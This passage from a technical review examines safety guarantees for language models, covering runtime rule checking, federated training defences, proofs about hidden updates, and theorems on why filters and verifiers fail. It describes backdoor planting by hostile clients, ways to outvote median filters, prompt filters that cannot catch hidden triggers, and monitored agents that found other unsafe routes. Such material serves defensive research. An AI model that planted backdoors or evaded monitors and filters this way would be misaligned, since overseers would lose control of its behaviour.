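Runtime verification avoids much of the gap by checking each output against a rule while the system runs. The check applies to the answer the user is about to receive, so it still works if the operator has changed the temperature, compressed the model or replaced it.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, designed a system that lets experts write such rules without much training in logic. One of their examples is Singapore's ban on chewing gum on railway premises:

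InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

In words, if x is on railway premises, x must not chew gum. The expert also describes each term in plain English. The system, RvLLM, then works as follows:

1. A component called the perception agent reads the conversation, lists the people and objects in it, and marks each term as true, false or unknown for each of them.
2. The system inserts those people and objects into the rule.
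3. A logic program works out what follows and looks for contradictions.
4. If it derives something new, the system asks the model about it and checks whether the reply agrees.

In one test story, Alex is chewing gum on a train when the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. The perception agent marks both people as being on the railway and Alex as chewing gum. The rule implies that Alex must not be chewing gum, so the system reports a violation. It can't determine whether the stranger is chewing gum, so it marks that as unknown.

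The follow-up question in step 4 can expose mistakes that the first answer doesn't. Suppose a model's first answer is that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Under one rule, multiplying both sides by a positive number preserves the order, so the system derives that 151.2 is greater than 152 and prompts the model to judge whether that is true. Answering no contradicts the first answer, but a model that repeats the mistake passes the check.

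Adding RvLLM raised the share of railway violations detected by between 15.7% and 50.2%, depending on the model. It caught nearly all the errors in 100 number comparisons, but only 52.2% of wrong solutions to inequalities, for which the experts' rules were incomplete. The logic is exact, but it relies on facts from the perception agent, so if the agent overlooks the gum, the system reports nothing. A rule about one answer also can't establish that the answer would remain stable if the prompt were reworded.

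Rules are harder to enforce on agents that take many actions in a row. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In a study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has replicated this second study.

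## A system that claims all four properties at once

Most of the methods described so far secure one property each. Mohammad and Bayazıt designed SafeLM to secure all four in one federated system, which makes it a useful test of whether such guarantees can hold at the same time.

### How SafeLM works

The clients fine-tune an adapter for a shared model with 7 billion parameters. A round goes like this:

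1. Each client trains on its own data. It mixes in adversarial examples, made by shifting the numbers that represent each word slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error.
2. It reduces every entry of its update to one bit. An entry becomes +1 if it is at least as large as the median absolute value in the update, and −1 otherwise.
3. It encrypts each bit with Paillier's scheme and sends the result.
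4. The server decrypts, takes the median of the clients' bits for each parameter, and moves the parameter in that direction.

When the finished model answers a question, a guard compares each claim with m retrieved passages and computes

score = (1/m) × Σ entailment(claim, passage) × confidence

Entailment is a classifier's judgement of whether the passage implies the claim. The system withholds or rewrites claims that score below 0.55.

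The table separates what Mohammad and Bayazıt prove from what they measure. The first figure in each pair is for a system without SafeLM's defences.

| Property | Stated goal | Proved | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of updates | The server cannot recover an update | Ciphertexts are secret from anyone without the key | Reconstruction quality: 31.7 → 15.1 dB |
| No backdoor | The model ignores triggers | A limit on each parameter's step | Success of one fixed trigger: 91.3% → 6.8% |
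| Flagged hallucinations | False claims are flagged or suppressed | Nothing | Hallucinated claims in news summaries: 34.7% → 20.5% |
| Stability | Rewording does not change behaviour | Nothing | Accuracy on adversarial text: 63.7% → 77.3% |

Some of the measurements don't involve a language model. The headline figure of 98% accuracy at detecting harmful content comes from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of network-traffic records with categories such as port scans. The privacy experiments use the same dataset. The detailed detection results come from a random forest, a collection of decision trees.

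### Checking the privacy claim

In SafeLM's published algorithm, the server generates the Paillier keys and keeps the secret one, so it can decrypt every client's update. The algorithm therefore protects updates only against outsiders, although Mohammad and Bayazıt write that the guarantee holds even if the server is fully compromised. To keep updates from the server, the clients would have to hold the secret key jointly or use secure aggregation.

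Their privacy proposition also states that no attack can reconstruct the data with a quality above 15.1 decibels. This measure comes from image processing, and 15.1 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 18% of the data's full range. The figure comes from one attack, and the encryption argument does not show that it holds for every attack. An attacker could ignore the ciphertext and always guess the average of the data. If the data's standard deviation is 10% of its range, that guess achieves 20 dB, so the proposition is false for such data even if the encryption is perfect.

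SafeLM's settings also list differential privacy with ε = 1, a clipping length of 0.1 and noise of 0.01. If 0.01 is the standard deviation of the noise, the zCDP formula gives an ε of about 98 for a single update at δ = 10⁻⁵. If 0.01 is instead multiplied by the clipping length to get the standard deviation, ε is in the thousands.

Encryption also undoes the saving in communication. An unprotected update takes 450 MB, or about 112 million 32-bit numbers. Sending one bit for each number reduces this to 14 MB. But Paillier encryption with SafeLM's key length turns each bit into a 4,096-bit ciphertext, so each client would send about 58 GB per round. Packing many bits into one ciphertext would reduce this. Mohammad and Bayazıt measured how much computation encryption requires with only 35 parameters.

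### Checking the other three

The backdoor bound limits only how far hostile clients can move each parameter, and as the toy filter showed, a short update can be enough to plant a trigger. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are hostile, and the 40 honest ones have no data relevant to a parameter, so their bits are coin flips. The hostile clients get the direction they want whenever at least 16 honest bits agree with them, which is about 92% of the time. This is most likely for parameters that matter only for a rare phrase. The measured success rate of 6.8% is encouraging, but it covers one fixed trigger, not an attacker who adapts to the median.

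The hallucination guard has no known error rate, because nobody calibrated its threshold of 0.55 against labelled answers. Averaging over passages can also make it withhold true claims and allow false ones. If the model is 90% confident in a true claim that one passage fully supports and four don't mention, the claim scores 0.18 and the system withholds it. A false claim with the same confidence scores 0.9 and passes if all five passages repeat it. Retrieval alone lowered the hallucination rate to 21.3%, close to the full system's 20.5%. The guard's contribution is unclear, since one table gives 23.1% for SafeLM without it and another gives 33.5%.

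The robustness training shifts each number in a word's vector by at most 0.01, but the stated property concerns changes that keep the meaning. The experiments on embedding regions showed that a region this small may contain no rewordings. The training seems to help, but SafeLM scored 77.3% on the altered text, where ordinary adversarial training already reached 74.2%. On the unaltered text, SafeLM scored 86.9%. If both tests used the same questions, at least 9.6% of its answers changed from right to wrong, so the strict version of the property is false for this model.

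Mohammad and Bayazıt acknowledge that their proof that training converges assumes a smooth error function and gradients of bounded variance, that the entailment classifier may be biased, and that most of the evaluation is in English. They leave formal guarantees for language models trained on data that differs between clients as an open problem. The convergence proof also uses a different rounding rule from the algorithm. Under the algorithm's rule, an update of (−4, −1, 2, 3) has a threshold of 2.5, so the 2 becomes −1 and moves its parameter in the wrong direction.

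Their own tests don't support their claim that the four protections reinforce each other, for example that adversarial training reduces hallucinations. The hallucination rate stayed at 20.5% without the adversarial training, and reconstruction quality stayed at 15.1 dB without the one-bit rounding.

### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

Even with better proofs, a combined system has to resolve a conflict between privacy and protection from hostile clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that secure aggregation was designed to compute sums, while many rules for resisting hostile clients need other operations on the individual updates. SafeLM's median seems to be one of these rules.

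With one-bit updates, the server can compute SafeLM's filter from the output of secure aggregation alone, because the median of an odd number of +1s and −1s is the sign of their sum. For example, if 30 clients send +1 and 21 send −1, the sum is 9 and the median is +1. The sum still reveals how many clients sent each value, and if they all sent the same value, it reveals everyone's bit.

This works only if every client sends +1 or −1. A hostile client could send a masked −100 and outvote everyone else. To prevent this, each client would have to prove that its hidden value is +1 or −1, which SafeLM doesn't require.

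For updates with more than one bit, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes a compromise called bucketing. The server receives one sum for each small group of clients and applies a robust rule to the sums. Larger groups hide each client's update better but are more likely to contain a hostile client. If 10 of 50 clients are hostile, the chance that a random group contains none of them is 64% for a group of two and 31% for a group of five.

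### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, use such proofs to limit the size of hidden updates:

1. The client commits to every entry of its update, so that it can't change them later.
2. It proves that each entry is within a fixed range.
3. To limit the update's total length, it also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than the limit.
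4. The server rejects any update whose proof fails.

The range check is necessary even when the server only needs to limit total length, because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for instance, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which becomes 0. Without step 2, a huge update could pass the length check.

Lycklama and colleagues also tested how well a length limit protects a model. In two image classifiers, an attacker with one client planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. A suitable limit stopped this attack. But an attacker who took part in every round could still plant a backdoor on rare inputs, reaching 50% success after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for photographs. Adding an artificial trigger to ordinary images made them behave like rare inputs, so the limit is weakest against the kind of backdoor that SafeLM is supposed to prevent.

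Lycklama and colleagues think the same phones are unlikely to take part in every round when a server picks a few from hundreds of thousands. But in SafeLM's experiments, all the clients join every round, as a group of hospitals probably would.

*EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any check on hidden updates, and trained a digit classifier with 100 clients in 2.4 seconds per round despite 10% poisoning. Hou, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *PriRoAgg* that length checks are too weak against advanced attacks, while some stronger filters reveal the distances between clients' updates. They propose a protocol that runs a range of robust rules without revealing those distances. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) filters updates by whether they point in a similar direction, and its proofs also hide how many clients the server rejected.

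The main obstacle for language models is size:

- The largest model in Lycklama and colleagues' tests had 818,000 weights.
- Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, report less than 80 seconds of computation per client for 250,000 entries. If the time grows in proportion, SafeLM's 112 million entries would take up to ten hours per round.
- Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, cut the number of exchanges with the server to three, compared with 9 to 13 for a version of ACORN that also withstands disruption. A client needs about 15 seconds for roughly 16,000 entries. They say that large language models are out of scope.

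Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo also question two earlier claims. Lycklama and colleagues, and Bell and colleagues for one of their protocols, claimed privacy against a server that doesn't follow the protocol. The usual proof of this relies on a simulator that changes a masking value later, but a client that has proved facts about its update has already committed to that value. Armadillo's own privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol.

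A client could instead prove that it computed its update correctly. *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites VeriLoRA, a system that does this for adapters and takes 122 to 249 seconds per training step. But a client that trains correctly on poisoned data would pass. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proves only that the change to a model's weights is small, sparse or of low rank. This takes 1.7 MB of communication, compared with 216 MB to send the whole change. Like a length limit, it restricts the weights but not what the model does when a trigger appears in its input.

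### What privacy noise does to the other guarantees

Noise added for differential privacy also makes hostile updates harder to filter out. If an update has a million entries and a length of 0.1, adding noise of 0.01 to each entry gives the noise a length of about 10. The honest updates then differ mainly in their noise, leaving little else for a rule such as Krum to compare. *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022) describes earlier proofs that existing filters and privacy noise are incompatible and that their effects on performance multiply. It proposes sending only the sign of each entry, and in its analysis the two effects then add instead of multiplying.

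Private training also makes models less factual. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. On AI topics, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning with ε = 8, the strictest privacy setting, brought no measurable benefit. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on facts from its original training data.

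In a smaller experiment, GPT-2 learned invented facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn them even when they appeared 60 times per pass. Noise spreads the model's probability over more tokens, including wrong ones.

Calibration suffers too, but it is easier to repair. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) identifies clipping as a major cause. Using a private method to adjust the confidence scores after training reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average, with little loss of accuracy.

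A conformal filter calibrated on a privately trained model keeps its guarantee, though it may have to remove more text. But private training doesn't protect the calibration examples, as Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. A private method for setting the threshold can protect them, but it adds noise, so the threshold has to be stricter.

The evidence is mixed on whether privacy and robustness conflict. Cresswell reviews studies in which private training made models easier to fool, and one in which all six adversarial defences tested made it easier to tell whose data a model had trained on. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, found that with careful settings and pre-training on public data, privately trained models can be harder to fool than non-private ones. With ε = 2, their image classifier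 got 72% of attacked photographs right, 9 percentage points more than a non-private one. None of these studies tested a large language model on reworded text.

### Four specifications that someone could check

These conflicts make a combined system slower and less accurate, but they don't make the four properties contradictory. For 50 clients, of which up to ten are hostile, the properties could read as follows:

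1. **Privacy.** A server that follows the protocol and colludes with up to ten clients learns only the sum of the other clients' updates, and the released adapters satisfy ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for each person's data. This takes a cryptographic proof and an account of the noise actually added.
2. **No backdoor.** On prompts from a named source, no one-token trigger pushes the rate of output that a named oracle rejects above 1%. By the earlier calculation, this takes about 69 million runs of the finished model without a failure.
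3. **Flagged hallucinations.** At most 10% of filtered answers to prompts from a named source contain a claim that a named reference doesn't support, and the filter keeps at least half of the supported claims. SafeLM's score could stay, but the developer would have to set its threshold on labelled answers and measure how much text survives.
4. **Stability.** For a question and a paraphrase drawn at random from named sources, the answer changes less than 1% of the time. This takes 300 pairs without a change.

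The tester has to check the last three properties on the same weights and settings. If each of those three certificates has 95% confidence, the confidence that all of them hold may be as low as 85%. Raising it to 95% requires about 98.3% confidence in each certificate, which increases the number of pairs from 300 to 408.

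## Arguments that such verification must fail

The four specifications above are modest, and three of them tolerate a small failure rate on chosen inputs. Several researchers argue that much stronger guarantees are impossible, and some conclude that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Their arguments draw on computability theory, mathematical logic, cryptography and the difficulty of defining words such as "harm".

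### No algorithm can judge every program

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to AI:

1. Safety depends on what a system does, not on how its code is written.
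2. Some systems are safe and others are not.
3. A truly general AI system can carry out any computation that a program can.
4. Therefore no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it is safe.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026.

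A gatekeeper can confirm that a program takes a forbidden action by running it until the action happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can confirm the safety of every safe program, because the next step might always be the forbidden one. A rule that the output must not depend on a secret is even harder to check. Suppose two copies of a program run with different secrets, and only one has published a line so far. The gatekeeper may be unable to tell whether the other copy will publish the same line later or never publish anything more. It therefore can't always confirm that a program leaks the secret or that it keeps it.

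*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that submits its own code to the verifier, and gives this construction for any property to which Rice's theorem applies. If the verifier approves the program, it violates the property, and otherwise it satisfies the property. An accurate verifier therefore can't approve the program, even though the program always satisfies the property. Pérez-Acle shows that such a program need not be much longer than the verifier's own code.

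These theorems rule out a verifier that is both sound and complete, but a sound verifier can still keep out unsafe programs by rejecting whatever it fails to prove safe. It will also reject some safe programs, which may be useful. The Linux operating system already does this with eBPF programs, which extend its core. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that rejects any program containing a forbidden instruction, even one that would never run. Among all possible toy programs with three states, the rule approved 71.9% of the safe ones, but with five states it approved only 47.3%.

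The main premise also doesn't apply to a language model with a limited context window and a maximum response length, because such a model always stops. Someone could in principle run it on every permitted prompt and compare any two responses in full, but there are far too many prompts to do this in practice. Limiting the running time doesn't make the problem easy either. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what happens within T steps must take roughly T steps on some programs, so it can't reliably be faster than running them. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised type of transformer can require exponential amounts of memory, but adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

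The worst cases also seem to be rare among programs not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when Pérez-Acle wrote a program to defeat each checker, every checker that used less than the full time budget misjudged the program written for it, so a developer who expects attackers can't rely on the miss rates for random programs.

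Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for a single fixed, finite system, though deciding it may be impractical. The remaining objection is that an AI that rewrites itself could become a different system, and no algorithm can always predict whether it will remain safe. For a deployed language model with fixed weights, this means the developer needs a new certificate for each new version, such as a fine-tuned one.

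### A proof about prompts that the filter already blocks

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a later version of this result to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. The proof goes like this:

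1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block.
2. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
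3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a proof of the statement for some x, it outputs x and stops.
4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed code takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long.
5. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output x, although the proof it had found says that every such program is longer than a million bits. The search therefore never succeeds, and the true statements in step 2 have no proof.

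Vassilev's proof is valid if the checker accepts only proofs of true statements, but it doesn't support his conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. Every prompt x in the proof is also, by definition, one that the policy blocks.

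The theorem holds even for a filter that blocks everything. Such a filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so all five steps apply to it, yet no prompt gets past it. The theorem also holds for a more useful service that accepts 1,000 approved questions about medicines, answers each with text that a pharmacist wrote, and blocks everything else. The proof would also work if x were a prime number instead of a blocked prompt, so it can't depend on anything about harm or language.

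Vassilev's example of a statement for the checker is that x is a prompt the policy considers unacceptable, but the proof doesn't show that any statement of that kind is unprovable.

A second version of the proof covers real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length, but it has a further problem. If short programs can output every blocked prompt, the statement in step 2 is false for each of those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because nobody can prove a false statement, but the unprovable statement in the theorem is supposed to be true.

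Gumbau Mezquita makes a better argument from Gödel's theorem, that some AI systems may be safe even though no proof of their safety exists. A sound verifier would have to reject those systems, the same consequence as with Rice's theorem. This argument does not apply to claims about a fixed, finite set of cases. If a model at temperature zero gives an acceptable answer to every ten-token prompt, a proof exists because one can list all the cases, though the proof would be extremely long.

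Vassilev may well be right that attackers can get past the filters now in use. The article cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. That result is evidence about those agents, and its strength doesn't depend on the theorem.

The practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem either. In a June 2026 news release, NIST presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating, and listed three measures that Vassilev recommends:

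- Red teams should keep looking for new attacks before real attackers find them.
- Developers should update the guardrails whenever someone finds a new attack.
- Operators should limit the damage that a successful attack can do and prepare to recover quickly.

The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This is sensible for any system whose developers can't prove that it resists attack, which includes every general-purpose chatbot.

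### Filters that are weaker than the model

Cryptography gives a stronger reason to doubt filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a filter that inspects prompts before they reach an untrusted model. They assume that:

- the filter runs much faster than the model;
- its designers can query the model but can't see its weights;
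- it must let nearly all prompts from an innocent source through;
- certain cryptographic puzzles take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut.

Under these assumptions, they prove that some models respond harmfully to prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Broadly, the model can perform computations on a prompt that the filter lacks the computing resources to repeat.

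This result, like the theorems on undetectable backdoors, is about what models could exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, but point out that people have dismissed theoretical weaknesses before, including one that an attacker then used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

A filter with as much computing power as the model falls outside the main theorem. Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about more powerful filters, but in those theorems the model has keys that help malicious users get past the filter. They exclude the filter that rejects everything, since it would be useless.

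Ball and colleagues also prove that filtering a model's outputs can be infeasible when harm depends on a judge that neither the model nor the filter can consult. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise from the response. A specification with a fixed, efficient oracle meets that condition, because the filter can run the oracle on each response. The oracle may still miss some responses that people would call harmful.

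Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters alone and need access to its architecture and weights. This supports verifying the model and how it was trained rather than relying on a filter that uses little compute.

### Words that have no formal definition

The specification problem is more serious for language models because harm, truth and meaning have no complete formal definition. A system can therefore pass a test used in their place without doing what people wanted.

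Mike Dodds' *Specifications Don't Exist*, published in 2025 by the formal methods company Galois, argues that verifying a system with a good specification is "not difficult, merely expensive", but that most systems don't have one. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the small cores of some operating systems do, because simple mathematics can describe their behaviour, their boundaries are clear, and users agree on what they should do. A web browser lacks such a specification, and a chatbot is even harder to specify because people often disagree about what a good answer is.

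Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on facts outside the conversation. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. The advice seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. The text of the advice stays the same, so no test based only on the text could classify it correctly both before and after the pathogen appears.

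### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes to deal with this by modelling the outside world explicitly. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some bound. The guarantee holds relative to the world model.

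Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. The specification would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every situation. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties, such as BEAVER's list of forbidden email addresses.

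Andrew Dickson criticised the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-authored the proposal, quotes and answers the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson mainly argues that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world itself. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, formal verification showed that the onboard software would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed. Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the side of caution. A checker that screens viruses could reject any virus with a protein that might let it into a human cell, without having to simulate a human body. This would also block some useful gene therapies, just as a sound gatekeeper rejects some safe programs.

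Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests an even simpler specification in a comment on Ammann's reply. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on a list approved by a safety board. The board would still have to decide what is safe, but the verifier would only have to prove that the machine obeys this rule.

Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues supports this concern. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Ammann answers that short guarantees can be enough if the operator keeps renewing them and a simpler backup system takes over when a check fails.

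Dickson and Ammann largely agree about chatbots. Dickson doesn't expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for safety to be formally specified in it. Ammann also says that the guarantees concern the formal world model, not large AI models themselves.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters defend the approach as feasible by citing narrow, well-understood systems, but argue for its importance by citing the dangers of general AI. He calls it "vaporware" and asks for a working demonstration. Another commenter considers that unfair because the proposal was less than a year old. The machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries have since shown that AI can do much of the work of verifying ordinary software. This supports the claim about narrow systems but provides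 little evidence for the claim about general AI.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research along these lines in its Safeguarded AI programme. When ARIA began the programme in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and it hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers.

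Those aims have since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were gaining the necessary skills. Dalrymple, then its director, proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. In May 2026, the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification, and its first application is cybersecurity. It lists medical devices and energy grids among possible later applications, but not chatbots.

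Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on the specifications, so the programme also funds research on how to help people write and check them, and how to decide whose preferences they should reflect.

### Which properties the arguments affect

The table applies the arguments to a fixed model with limited prompts and responses, except where it mentions agents.

| Argument | Privacy of updates | No backdoor | Flagged hallucinations | Stability |
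|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No effect on a proof about one known protocol | Limits proofs about agents that write and run programs | No effect on a statistical bound | No effect, though checking every prompt is infeasible |
| Vassilev's theorem | None | None | None | None |
| Hardness of filtering | None | A fast prompt filter may miss a trigger | None if people can check the claims | None |
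| Missing specification | Little, once the developer chooses whose data to protect | Someone must define bad output | Someone must define truth | Someone must define both "same meaning" and "same answer" |

These arguments largely do not affect privacy, because its definitions refer only to data, probabilities and an attacker's computing power. Hard cryptographic problems even help privacy, since secure aggregation relies on them. The impossibility theorem for detecting hallucinations from true statements alone does not apply to the conformal filter, which uses labelled false claims.

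Stability depends most on informal judgement, and a mistake in the definition of either a paraphrase or agreement can make a correct proof misleading. If the specification names a source of paraphrases, as the one above does, and a test for agreement, critics can see and challenge those choices without finding a flaw in the proof.
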